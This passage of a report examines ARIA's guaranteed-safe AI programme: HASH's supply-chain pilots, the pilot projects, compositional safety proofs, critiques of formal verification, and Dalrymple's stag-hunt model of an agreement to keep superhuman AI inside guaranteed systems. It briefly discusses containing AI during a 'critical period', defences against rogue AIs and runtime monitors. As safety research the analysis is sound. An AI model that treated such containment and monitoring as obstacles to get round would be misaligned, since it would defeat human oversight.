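Most of HASH's applications would start as certified advice, in which the AI system recommends an action, the gatekeeper checks the likely consequences in the world model, and a person decides whether to go ahead. In certified control, the AI system acts without approval, within limits proved in advance or checked by a verifier while the system runs.

A certificate for advice covers only what would happen if staff followed the recommendation unchanged. HASH found that people want to edit AI recommendations, but if a planner changes even one shipment in a certified plan, the certificate no longer applies. The verifier would have to check the edited plan too, fast enough that busy staff don't skip the check.

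The staff also have to trust the certificate. According to HASH, people who can't trace the reasoning behind a recommendation often repeat the analysis by hand, even when the AI system has a low error rate, so the system adds to their work. A proof certificate could spare them this if they trust the world model, but otherwise they will probably spend the time checking its assumptions.

Control also needs a backup, and supply chains often lack an obviously safe one. In the grid example, the backup controller could keep a gas plant running and waste some fuel. Quarantining a doubtful shipment of medicine protects patients from a spoiled product but may leave them without the medicine. Which outcome is worse depends on the medicine and how much of it the hospital has left.

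HASH recommends that companies automate in stages. They would first combine their data and document how they make decisions, then add monitoring and forecasting. An AI system would start recommending actions only in the fifth stage, with people approving or rejecting each one, and would carry out suitable decisions itself only in the sixth. HASH says that every stage is valuable on its own. This makes starting easier, but a company could also stop at forecasting, get much of the benefit and never need a gatekeeper.

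HASH also argues that human review is not enough if AI is to act quickly and at scale. The argument is strong for the grid, where a response has to come within seconds, but weaker for supply chains, where staff often have hours to reroute a shipment and years to plan a factory.

### Trials, bridges, cars and phone networks

In his August 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple planned pilots of 12 to 15 months. Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* reports that nine teams received funding. If they shared the whole first-phase budget of £5.4m, each received £600,000 on average, enough for a small research project but hardly enough for a certified product.

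Mind Foundry, an AI company, worked with the engineering consultancy WSP on the maintenance of Britain's 100,000 road and rail bridges and similar structures. Their AI agents would forecast the condition of each structure and recommend when to repair it. A certificate could state that, under a proposed schedule and budget, the chance of any bridge becoming unsafe in the next five years stays below a given limit. Engineers would have plenty of time to examine the agents' advice. But bridges rarely collapse, so modellers have few examples of the event whose probability they want to bound. WSP cut costs by 48% with Mind Foundry's existing inspection software, the company reports, but that software compares images of defects and comes with no safety proof.

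Lindus Health (2025), which runs clinical trials for drug developers, announced a project with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford. The AI system would recommend trial designs to researchers with verifiable guarantees, so it is another example of certified advice. Some properties of a trial are well suited to proof. For example, a trial with 85 patients in each of two groups has about a 90% chance of detecting a treatment effect of half a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level. That chance can be proved mathematically, but only by assuming the size of the effect, which depends on biology. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the chance falls to 74%.

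Automated driving calls for control because a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve each manoeuvre. According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), a team led by Simon Burton received £460,000 to study in simulation how developers could safely use frontier AI in a driving system. Engineers already have methods for assuring narrow components, such as object classifiers, and the team set out to study what happens when AI takes on a broader role.

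The York team also planned to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include mathematical proofs, but a human assessor has to judge whether the whole argument is convincing. That makes it weaker than a proof certificate that a small program can check, but it fits the standards and regulations that carmakers already follow.

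ARIA also listed telecommunications as a target area. Dalrymple's call included allocating radio beams in real time, to save transmitters' energy, and planning a network's long-term expansion. A phone company could therefore need both certified control for its transmitters, which adjust too quickly for human approval, and certified advice for the managers who decide where to build new ones.

### Pilots, but no production system

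SAILS did most of the groundwork that ARIA asked for in the first round. It produced process models, draft specifications and industrial contacts, and there is a separate feature on it on the web page of Dalrymple's former programme. The exception was access to data, which HASH calls the most consistent barrier to pilots.

SAILS has not reached the larger aim of 2024, which was for an organisation to run a guaranteed system in production. HASH planned pilots for 2026 with multinational firms it did not name, and offered them its platform for free. When ARIA interviewed the company in June 2026, the pilots were under way, but Vilkinsons still described real-world applications as a goal for the following year. He hoped to work with companies in biopharmaceuticals, chemicals, defence and food production. HASH's accounts of the project include no measured reduction in shortages or waste, and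 no proof certificate for a real supply-chain decision.

ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few, but it dropped the planned second phase, which was to produce deployable products, when it moved its application funding to cybersecurity. As a result, the first round never tested whether a gatekeeper could run part of a supply chain better than the existing staff and software do. ARIA attributed the change to rapid progress in frontier AI, not to any failure by the teams, so the cancellation is only weak evidence against the idea. HASH will now have to find customers who are willing to pay for proofs when they could buy AI forecasting tools that don't provide any.

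A success at one company would not automatically spread to others. Under ARIA's terms, the application teams own the models and control systems they develop, so a second drug manufacturer might have to pay for HASH's world model or build its own. Either way, it would have to interview its own planners.

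## The shared toolkit and the step from one domain to many

ARIA intended its tooling strand to spare the next drug company most of the work that HASH did. If every application needed its own modelling language, proof software and team of mathematicians, few operators could afford a gatekeeper. Dalrymple wanted a tool that would let experts with no mathematical training model their own systems, and he wanted models from different fields to fit together.

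### One language and one checker

Each field already has modelling languages that suit it. Grid engineers write differential equations. Epidemiologists may use a Markov process, in which people jump at random between states such as healthy and infected. A logistics analyst may draw a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from stage to stage as events happen. But it is hard to prove anything about a system whose parts are modelled in different languages. Dalrymple wanted a common generalisation, and his list of languages to unify ranged from differential equations to probabilistic programs, in which he included large language models.

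Dalrymple called this goal a "meta-ontology". An ontology lists the kinds of things in the world and the relations between them, and a meta-ontology is a framework for writing ontologies. Differential equations are one example, because they give rules for how quantities change without fixing what the quantities are. Dalrymple left the list open because of AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument, in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that the outside world is too complex for programmers to build into AI systems by hand. Domain experts and AI assistants would fill in the content, one field at a time.

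Dalrymple illustrates the links between fields with a lockdown that changes electricity demand. An epidemic model could predict how many people will be at home, and a grid model could use that number as an input. A proof about the grid could then cover the weeks of lockdown, which a grid model alone could treat only as an unexplained shift in demand. In his other example, a vaccine research programme changes the course of the epidemic. If all three models were connected, a delay in vaccine research could affect a proof about power supply.

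When models are connected, a change to one can undermine proofs about another. Programmers usually store models and proofs as text, and when two people edit the same file, their software shows which lines clash. Ammann wants a database that stores structured objects and identifies the constraint that a clash violates. Suppose one team's proof relies on vehicle charging staying below 500 MW, and another team changes the charging model so that it can reach 600 MW. The database would refuse to merge the two versions and point to the 500 MW limit. It would also recheck only what the change affects, since otherwise every small correction would take longer to check as the library grew.

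Dalrymple wanted a single certificate language that would cover as many existing proof methods as possible. People would then have to verify only one checker, however many applications relied on it. But a bug in that checker could cast doubt on every certificate.

Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd introduced in 1970, and to SQL, the database language that grew out of it. She moved the £18m earmarked for the cancelled machine-learning strand into tooling, and by May 2026 the tooling strand was fully funded. The programme was still aiming to deliver a reference definition of the common language.

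### What would get cheaper

Suppose a world model has 50 components, and each takes an expert a month to write and audit. The first application takes 50 months of work. If a second application can reuse 45 of them, and an expert needs two days to check that each one fits its new setting, the work falls to about nine months, nearly half of it checking. By the hundredth application there may be almost nothing new to write, but experts still have to do the checks, and stakeholders still have to agree on a safety specification. Some of what a model needs may never be added to a library, such as the unwritten knowledge of the planners HASH interviewed.

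Ammann says in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that operators can also save work by keeping the same world model and specification when they replace one AI system with a newer one. This saving is more plausible because the environment has not changed.

Ammann's 2026 thesis measures progress along two axes. *Scope* is the kinds of system people can model and verify. It widens from software to systems with physical equipment and neural networks, from one program to many running at once, and from certain outcomes to probabilities and then to ranges of probabilities. *Scale* is how close the verified work gets to deployment. It grows from toy examples to components, then subsystems, then whole systems that stay verified while people maintain them, connect them to other things and attack them.

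A proof about one simulated battery under random demand has fairly wide scope but hardly any scale, while the reverse is true of a verified operating-system kernel that runs on real machines. Gatekeepers in a hundred industries would need both scope and scale. Maintenance would probably be the hard part, because a certificate for a grid that gains new devices every week can quickly become outdated.

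### Two controllers that rely on each other

Nobody can verify a city's electricity, transport and phone networks as one system, because they have far too many joint states. Engineers can instead use assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985. Each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does.

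Suppose a city has 100,000 electric cars with 7 kW chargers, which would draw 700 MW if they all charged at once. The proof for the grid controller assumes that charging never exceeds 500 MW and shows that the voltage then stays normal. Another company runs a controller that staggers the charging, and its proof shows that the cars never draw more than 500 MW. Together, the two proofs show that the voltage stays normal. The grid operator does not have to model when people drive to work, and the charging company does not have to model the grid.

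If the guarantees are probabilistic, the risks add. Let the chance that charging exceeds its limit be at most 10⁻⁴ a year, and let the chance that the voltage fails while charging is within its limit also be at most 10⁻⁴. Then

```
P[ voltage fails ]  ≤  P[ charging exceeds 500 MW ]
                       + P[ voltage fails, charging within 500 MW ]
                    ≤  2 × 10⁻⁴
```

So far the dependence runs in one direction. Now suppose that chargers switch off when the voltage drops and all restart together when it recovers. The charging company can keep to 500 MW only while the voltage stays normal, so its proof has to assume normal voltage. But the grid operator guarantees normal voltage only if charging stays within 500 MW. The argument is now circular, and the two proofs establish only that both conditions hold or both fail. They don't rule out a city with 700 MW of charging and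 a collapsing voltage.

A time delay can break the circle. Suppose that normal voltage now keeps charging within its limit for the next second, and that charging within its limit now keeps the voltage normal for the next second. If the voltage is normal and charging is within its limit at the start, both will still be true a second later and, by repetition, from then on. After a blackout the voltage isn't normal at the start, so the operator would need a separate proof for the restart.

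### What Capucci and Myers prove

In 2024 Dalrymple listed as an open question whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could combine into a proof for the whole. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, answer it for several kinds of system. Both have ARIA funding. For a machine that moves in steps, they require two things:

```
safe now, and input meets the assumption   ⇒   safe at the next step
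safe now                                   ⇒   output meets the guarantee
```

The second line makes the output depend only on the machine's present state, not on its current input, so two such machines can rely on each other without circularity. If both start safe, both outputs meet their guarantees. If each machine's guarantees cover what the other assumes, both inputs are acceptable, and both machines are safe at the next step.

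Capucci and Myers prove that this works for any number of parts, provided the wiring between them also passes a check. The parts' guarantees, together with the combined system's assumptions about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole. If the charging company could promise only 520 MW and the grid proof assumed 500 MW, the wiring would fail this check, and the engineers would find the mismatch before connecting anything.

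Another of their results is that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed system if the simplification follows the detailed system's behaviour exactly. Engineers could then prove something once about a simple model and apply it to many complicated systems, but most of the simplifications they use are approximate.

Capucci and Myers also treat Lyapunov functions, quantities that shrink as a system settles down. In a connected system, the parts keep disturbing one another, so a part's function V may sometimes rise. Stability requires V to fall whenever it is large compared with the disturbance. They show that certificates of this kind combine, but that each connection adds a "slack", an allowance for how strongly the parts disturb one another. The combined certificate proves stability only if the total slack is small enough.

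Simple numbers show how this can limit growth. Suppose V₁ for the grid and V₂ for vehicle charging would each die away at a rate equal to their own size, and each pushes the other up at 0.4 times its size:

```
dV₁/dt  ≤  −V₁ + 0.4 V₂
dV₂/dt  ≤  −V₂ + 0.4 V₁

so   d(V₁ + V₂)/dt  ≤  −0.6 (V₁ + V₂)
```

The total shrinks, so the pair is stable. If the city adds heat pumps that interact just as strongly with both, the rate of shrinkage falls from 0.6 to 0.2 times the total, and the three together are still stable. If it then adds data centres that interact just as strongly with the other three, the pushes come to 1.2 times the total, which can now grow at 0.2 times its size. The four systems may therefore be unstable together, even though each is stable on its own. The engineers would have to weaken the connections, for example by putting batteries between the data centres and the grid.

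Capucci and Myers prove their results mathematically, so the principle is solid, but they concentrate on the abstract algebra and leave practical tools to future work. The Lyapunov result concerns stability under differential equations and doesn't give the yearly probability of harm that a gatekeeper needs. They plan to extend the theory to certificates for random systems.

### Ten thousand guarantees

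Small risks add up even when every proof is correct. Suppose each certified system has at most a 10⁻⁴ chance of causing harm in a year. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the only safe upper bound on the chance of at least one harmful failure is the sum of the individual bounds. The calculations below are illustrative and come from neither thesis.

| Certified systems | Summed bound | Highest possible value if failures are independent |
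|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

For 1,000 systems, the upper bound on the chance of harm somewhere each year is 10%. For 10,000 systems it is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed that. Proving that the systems fail independently would help little, since the chance could still be as high as 63%.

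The same sum does cap the expected number of systems that cause harm, at one a year for 10,000 systems. That may be acceptable if the harm is a spoiled pallet of vaccine, but not if it is a national blackout. Specifications for many systems therefore have to account for how bad each failure would be.

Tighter bounds would reduce only the risks that the model includes. To keep the total from those risks at 1% a year, each of 10,000 systems would need a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, and each of a million systems would need 10⁻⁸. Suppose that each system also has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of causing harm through something the modellers left out. Then 10,000 systems would cause about ten such harms a year, and tightening the proved bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would make little difference.

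A joint model, which describes how failures occur together, could also lower the total. Suppose all 10,000 controllers fail only in an extreme solar storm, which has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of occurring in a given year. The chance of any harm that year is then 10⁻⁴ instead of 1, but if harm does occur, every controller fails at once. Each system's own certificate is the same whether the failures are independent or share this cause.

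This matters most for disasters. If failures are independent, the chance that 100 or more of the systems fail in the same year is practically zero, but in the solar-storm case it is 10⁻⁴. The separate certificates prove only that it is at most 1%. Proving a tighter bound requires modelling the connections between the systems, which is the strongest reason to want models that link across fields.

The shared toolkit would create some of these connections. If 500 applications reuse a battery model that contains a mistake, all 500 proofs start from the same false premise. Version control could at least list the affected certificates once somebody had found the mistake.

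### Can the models be accurate enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will prove strong guarantees about AI in the physical world any time soon. He says that proofs are about symbols, and that no engineered system comes with a proof of what it will do in the world. One of the main papers he criticises is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that sets out the general approach behind ARIA's programme.

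Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software. Developers of self-driving cars have also spent heavily on formal methods, but their cars do not come with a guarantee against crashing.

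These cases show that success with software is poor evidence of success with physical systems. They also suggest that modelling and measurement, more than proof search, will determine how quickly gatekeepers spread. Faster AI provers do little to fill gaps in the data about a particular network or factory. But a lack of past examples doesn't show that guarantees are impossible, especially where few people have tried to produce them.

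Dickson argues partly against a stronger claim than the position paper makes. He writes that advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm, as Dalrymple's formula does. This reply answers the objection about zero failure rates but doesn't address the objection about models.

Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but does not have to be exact. A model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps for many things the system never will. A proof that covers all the behaviour in the model therefore also covers the real system.

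The two sides disagree most sharply over biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires a simulation of the whole human body. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a safety check could use a far simpler model. It could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a cell. This simpler check would also block some useful gene therapies.

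Ammann is right that a cautious check can avoid most of the simulation. However, her check covers only infection, while Dickson also mentions DNA inserted into cells with gene-editing tools. Even checking for infection alone may be infeasible. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

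Allowing more possibilities can always make a model sound, but it is hard to keep the model narrow enough to be useful. A model in which any demand for electricity is possible would be sound, but no grid controller could pass a test against it. The distributor who knew only the mean and variance of demand had the same problem, and needed about ten times the safety stock. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that were both sound and informative. Ammann's example of a good simplification is a Google DeepMind robot that plays table tennis. Its simulator represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which is good enough for the robot to beat most people, but she notes that nobody has certified the size of the error.

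Ammann also relies on runtime monitoring to catch errors in the model. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is, so the same commenter seems wrong to think that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But the monitor helps only if the sensors reveal the problem and there is time to switch.

A system is harder to assure when AI has to interpret its sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, note that a self-driving car uses machine learning to build its picture of the road, and that from what they call the dependability perspective, nobody can assure that picture's accuracy. This is less of a problem for grid controllers, which can read frequency and voltage directly from meters.

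### Building systems that can be verified

Engineers can sometimes avoid a modelling problem by changing the system. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe AI with the physicist Max Tegmark, made this point in reply to Dickson. Engineers only need to verify the programs they choose to build, which answers the common objection that no procedure can verify every possible program. They can also look for cases that some method can verify quickly, which weakens a more theoretical objection. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case.

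Good design is less helpful for controlling effects on other people's systems. Another commenter on Dickson's post accepted that a programmer could prove how a program behaves, but asked how anyone could prove that its ordinary messages would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's old database server. The proof would have to cover every other system the program might interact with. Assume-guarantee reasoning partly addresses this, because the server's owner could certify what the server tolerates, but it depends on the owner taking part.

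A commenter in the same discussion also argued that engineers' approximations are mostly local. People simplify one way for optical fibre and another for friction, the commenter said, and then overbuild to allow for effects they cannot model. If this is right, a component from the library may be accurate in one application and misleading in the next. A battery model fitted to homes at 20°C might be wrong for a bus depot in January. The library would have to record the conditions under which each model holds, and every new user would have to show that those conditions apply.

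Organisations also have to be able to rely on each other's certificates. Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but her 2026 thesis still lists the problem among the programme's open challenges. In the charging example, the grid operator relies on another company's software, so it needs evidence that the company is running the certified version.

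Ammann doesn't expect the approach to work everywhere. Like Dalrymple, she favours fields with solid science and without chaotic behaviour. She excludes chatbots, as well as problems that depend on what particular people do, unless large numbers average out their behaviour. Each gatekeeper would be narrow, but many together could cover a wide range of uses. Her argument makes it plausible that the approach could spread through well-understood engineering, but she doesn't show that the models there would be tight enough to be useful, or how fast the cost would fall.

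The averaging can also fail if drivers stop acting independently. If each of the 100,000 drivers has an independent 10% chance of charging at a given hour, demand will almost always be within 3 MW of 70 MW. But if the electricity supplier cuts its price at midnight, many drivers may start charging at once, and demand could jump towards 700 MW. A hard limit in the charging equipment would still hold demand to 500 MW, and proving this would not require a model of the drivers.

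## The 2024 argument for an international agreement

A cheap toolkit would help willing operators adopt gatekeepers, but a developer could still release a superhuman AI system without one. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple therefore proposed a second route to wide use, an agreement among competing developers and states to keep superhuman AI inside guaranteed systems. He called this the programme's "most aspirational theory of change", and he thought each of the programme's technical demonstrations would be valuable even without an agreement.

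### A limited period under guarantee

Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would lead scientists around the world to agree on four claims:

- Developers can make progress while using frontier AI only inside guaranteed systems.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- This would take less than 15 years, after which people could safely release superhuman agents.
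- Until then, guaranteed systems would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

He argued that if the competitors believed all this, accepting the restriction could be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

The agreement would cover all of its members' superhuman AI, even in fields such as advertising, but it would not bind anyone who did not join.

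He gave the reason for a limited period in the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, an interview published in January 2025. At present, he said, the main danger is that people misuse AI. Eventually AI may be so capable that it would be hubris to think anyone could contain it. In the "critical period" between these stages, an AI system is too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let people talk to, but containment is still possible. He expected this period to last six or seven years if developers simply kept scaling up; an agreement would prolong it.

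During the critical period, the contained AI would design many narrow agents, each with its own guarantee. Some would mainly earn money, for example by finding new battery materials. Others would block routes a rogue AI might use to attack. Dalrymple's examples include automated factories for devices that monitor aircraft cabins for new pathogens, and software and hardware with no exploitable bugs.

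He also told the Future of Life Institute that most leading developers had no plan for AI above a critical level of capability except to stop. A system with safety guarantees is an improvement on stopping if it earns any money at all.

### The two-player game

In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple modelled the decision as a game between two players, who could be companies or states. Each chooses safe or mainstream development, and they race to build the most powerful AI. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If they choose differently, the safe player has a 5% chance.

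The risk of a catastrophic accident is 50% if the winner used mainstream development and 0.6% if it used safe development. An accident leaves both players with nothing. If mainstream AI wins without an accident, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 0.1. If safe AI wins, the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner, because safe development would be a shared project.

Safe development yields only a fraction α of the value of mainstream development, because the players have to wait for most of the benefits. Let T be the length of the restriction in years, and α0 the interim value share during those years. Then

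```
α  =  α0 (1 − γ^T)  +  γ^T        with  γ = 1 / 1.0533
```

The factor γ discounts future value at 5.33% a year, so £1 next year counts as about 95p today. At that rate, the years after year T account for a fraction γ^T of all the value that unconstrained AI would ever produce. The players get all of the value from those years and a fraction α0 of the rest.

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumed that T is 10 years and α0 is 16.9%. Since γ^10 is about 0.595, α comes to 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. The payoffs follow:

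```
both safe                  0.994 × 0.66 (almost equal for both)       ≈ 0.66
safe against mainstream    0.05 × 0.994 × 0.66  +  0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1   ≈ 0.08
mainstream against safe    0.95 × 0.5 × 1  +  0.05 × 0.994 × 0.66     ≈ 0.51
both mainstream            0.5 × (0.5 × 1  +  0.5 × 0.1)              ≈ 0.28
```

| | The other plays safe | The other plays mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| A player plays safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
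| A player plays mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe development, neither wants to switch, because its payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream development, neither wants to be the only one to switch to safe development, because its payoff would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the players can remain in the second even though both prefer the first.

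Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so each has to trust the other. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by cheating even when the other cooperates, so trust doesn't help.

The payoffs determine whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. According to the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma if it costs a country 1 and lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival. Under a few assumptions, using them is a stag hunt when each side can destroy the other. Dalrymple's argument therefore depends on whether his payoffs describe AI correctly.

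### How long the players would wait

Dalrymple doesn't give a general cut-off for α, but one follows from his numbers. If the other player is safe, staying safe has to pay more than switching:

```
stay safe:     0.994 × 0.995 × α                          =  0.989α
switch:        0.95 × 0.5  +  0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × α     =  0.475 + 0.049α

0.989α  >  0.475 + 0.049α      when      α > 0.505
```

The 0.995 is the average of the safe winner's full share and the safe loser's 99%.

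The cut-off is close to one half because a player who switches gives up an almost certain payoff of α for a roughly even chance of a payoff of 1. The safe player's 5% chance of winning hardly affects the cut-off, and the loser's 10% does not affect it at all. As a rule of thumb, cooperation is stable if α is greater than the chance that mainstream AI avoids an accident.

With an interim value share of 5%, α stays above the cut-off for restrictions of up to about 14 years. With a share of 20%, the limit is about 18 and a half years. The thesis's two headline limits are therefore slightly inconsistent, because a restriction of exactly 15 years with a share of exactly 5% gives an α of 0.49, which is below the cut-off. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

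The interim value share matters surprisingly little. If the guaranteed systems earned nothing, the players would still wait up to 13 years, and a 5% share adds only one year. In his interview, Dalrymple suggested that players would not give up AI-driven growth altogether but might accept a restriction that still let AI into 15% of the economy. In his own model, a 15% share extends the limit from 13 years to about 17, but a complete stop of 10 years would also be stable.

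The guaranteed systems are still useful because the players need them to build the defences. Without these systems, T could be much longer than 13 years. The systems also provide early profits, which count for little in the formula but may matter a great deal to a politician or an investor.

Dalrymple thought that a successful programme would change the players' beliefs. A chart in the thesis compares their beliefs in 2024 with those he expected them to hold after a success, and with how things would really be. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his formulas.

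| | Years needed | Interim value share | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 | 20% | 0.68 | Stag hunt |

When α is below about 0.28, the game is a deadlock, in which both players would rather race each other than cooperate, even if mutual cooperation were guaranteed. Between 0.28 and 0.505, it is a prisoner's dilemma. The chart puts the interim value share in the successful case at 20% and the appendix puts it at 16.9%, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

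The argument therefore depends most on how long the defences would take, and any estimate of that is hard to support with evidence. Dalrymple does not forecast how long it would take to protect the world's software and detect new pathogens early. In the thesis, Dalrymple asks only whether cooperation would be rational if the defences took 10 years.

The answer also depends heavily on how impatient the players are. Dalrymple used a discount rate of 5.33% a year to reflect the time preference of large investors. The figure comes from the federal funds rate, the American central bank's overnight interest rate, and includes inflation. With a 5% interim value share, a discount rate of 3% would support a restriction of about 25 years. A rate of 10% would support less than eight years, which is too short even for Dalrymple's central case of 10 years.

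The model assumes that both players discount the future at the same rate. If their rates differ, an agreement lasts only if the less patient player wants it to. A start-up whose investors expect a 15% annual return would want to leave any agreement that restricted it for more than about five years, while a government with a 3% discount rate would still want to stay. The government might then have to force the start-up to comply, a relationship the game does not include.

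The formula also treats the value of AI as the same every year before discounting. If the potential value of AI grew by 3% a year whatever the players did, the limit for a 5% share would rise from 14 years to about 33. But if growth started only after the release, because people first had to learn how to use superhuman agents, the restriction would delay the growth too and the limit would not rise.

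### What if mainstream AI is less dangerous?

In a footnote, Dalrymple calls the 50% accident risk "minimally confident" and derives it from a mathematical way of expressing ignorance, so it is not a forecast. If one of two possible outcomes is counted as 0 and the other as 1, an estimate of 50% is always off by 0.5, while any other estimate could be further off.

That is a reasonable way to choose a number when there is no evidence. However, players with billions of pounds at stake will use their own estimates, and the argument is very sensitive to them. At Dalrymple's central point, cooperation is stable only if the accident risk of mainstream AI is above about 34%. The next table gives the longest stable restriction for other risks, again calculated from his formulas.

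| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Limit with a 5% interim value share | Limit with a 20% interim value share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 7.1 years | 8.8 years |
| 50% | 14.2 years | 18.5 years |
| 70% | 25.5 years | 39 years |

A government that put the risk at 10%, still an extraordinary danger, would accept a restriction of only about two years. This follows from valuing an accident at 0 and success at 1, which makes the players risk-neutral even when the whole future is at stake. Governments more averse to catastrophe would wait longer.

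A restriction can be stable at a lower accident risk if people discount the future less. Dalrymple drew a second chart with a discount rate of 1%, which he described as suited to the distant future. By the same arithmetic, a 10-year restriction is stable at that rate for any mainstream accident risk above about 9%. Differences in discount rates could therefore explain much of the disagreement about whether to wait, even among people who agree about the danger.

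Dalrymple's 0.6% figure for the risk of safe development is less critical. At the central point, cooperation would still hold with a risk of up to about 24%, including the danger that the defences fail once the players release superhuman agents. At the point labelled "perception after success", with 13 years and a 6% share, it would hold only up to a risk of about 7%.

### Trusting the other player

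Each player in the matrix chooses without seeing the other's choice, so the better equilibrium requires each to expect the other to play safe. Let r be the probability that the other player does so. Playing safe then pays more if

```
0.66r + 0.08(1 − r)  >  0.51r + 0.28(1 − r),      or      r > 0.57
```

At the central point, a player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will play safe should race. At the point labelled "perception after success", a player needs to be about 87% confident that the other will play safe before doing the same. A programme could therefore turn a deadlock into a stag hunt and still leave both players racing.

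Verification would help by raising r. It could also deter cheating, because a player who discovers in time that the other has switched can switch too, and the cheater then gets 0.28 instead of 0.51. If the players caught half of all cheating in time, the longest stable restriction with a 5% interim value share would lengthen from 14 years to about 20.

The players could also make losing less frightening. If the loser of a mainstream race kept half the value instead of 10%, a player at the central point would need only 41% confidence to play safe. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore help an agreement form, but it would not make the agreement more stable once both sides had joined.

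Dalrymple saw a lack of common knowledge as a major obstacle. Each side has to know that the stakes are high, know that the other side knows it, and know that the other side is aware of this. Otherwise a side may race because it expects its rival to mistake the game for a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the heads of the leading AI companies had this common knowledge, but many other decision-makers in the companies and in governments did not. He hoped a safe, contained demonstration of an AI system behaving dangerously would persuade them.

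The real race has more than two players, so a player needs more confidence in each rival. Suppose a player has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can put everyone else in the losing position by racing. If the payoffs stay the same, the player needs to be 57% confident that all five will play safe, which requires about 89% confidence in each.

But more players could make racing less attractive. Dalrymple's game has only one possible accident, which depends on the winner's method. If two mainstream projects each had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 75%. Racing against another mainstream player would then be worth about 0.14, and a player would need only 28% confidence to cooperate. The two-player model leaves out effects in both directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

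Critics have focused more on whether the proofs are possible than on this game. Dickson's objection to guarantees about the physical world, for example, implies that the first claim is false, which would undermine the consensus before any negotiations began. In the programme's defence, the forum post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* describes a key motivation for ambitious projects of this kind as changing the incentives behind a "race to the bottom", by making it less risky to bet on a credible safe path. This weaker argument doesn't depend on the 50% or the 15 years. A working demonstration would make safe development more attractive whatever the exact payoffs are, though perhaps not attractive enough to be chosen.

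Ammann has since come to think that timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely. Dalrymple now appears to believe that global coordination around the safe use of AI is no longer plausible, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, Web Directions' summary of a later interview.

### Checking each other's certificates

Dalrymple wanted the programme's tools to become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that would give the parties reason to trust each other. They would use it to check certificates from each other's AI systems that prove the systems comply with internationally agreed norms.

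Suppose a laboratory in one country uses superhuman AI to produce a controller for chemical plants. Experts from a rival country would read the world model and the safety specification, and test whether the specification met the agreed norms. They would then run the certificate through their own copy of the proof checker, and so would not have to trust the laboratory or its AI.

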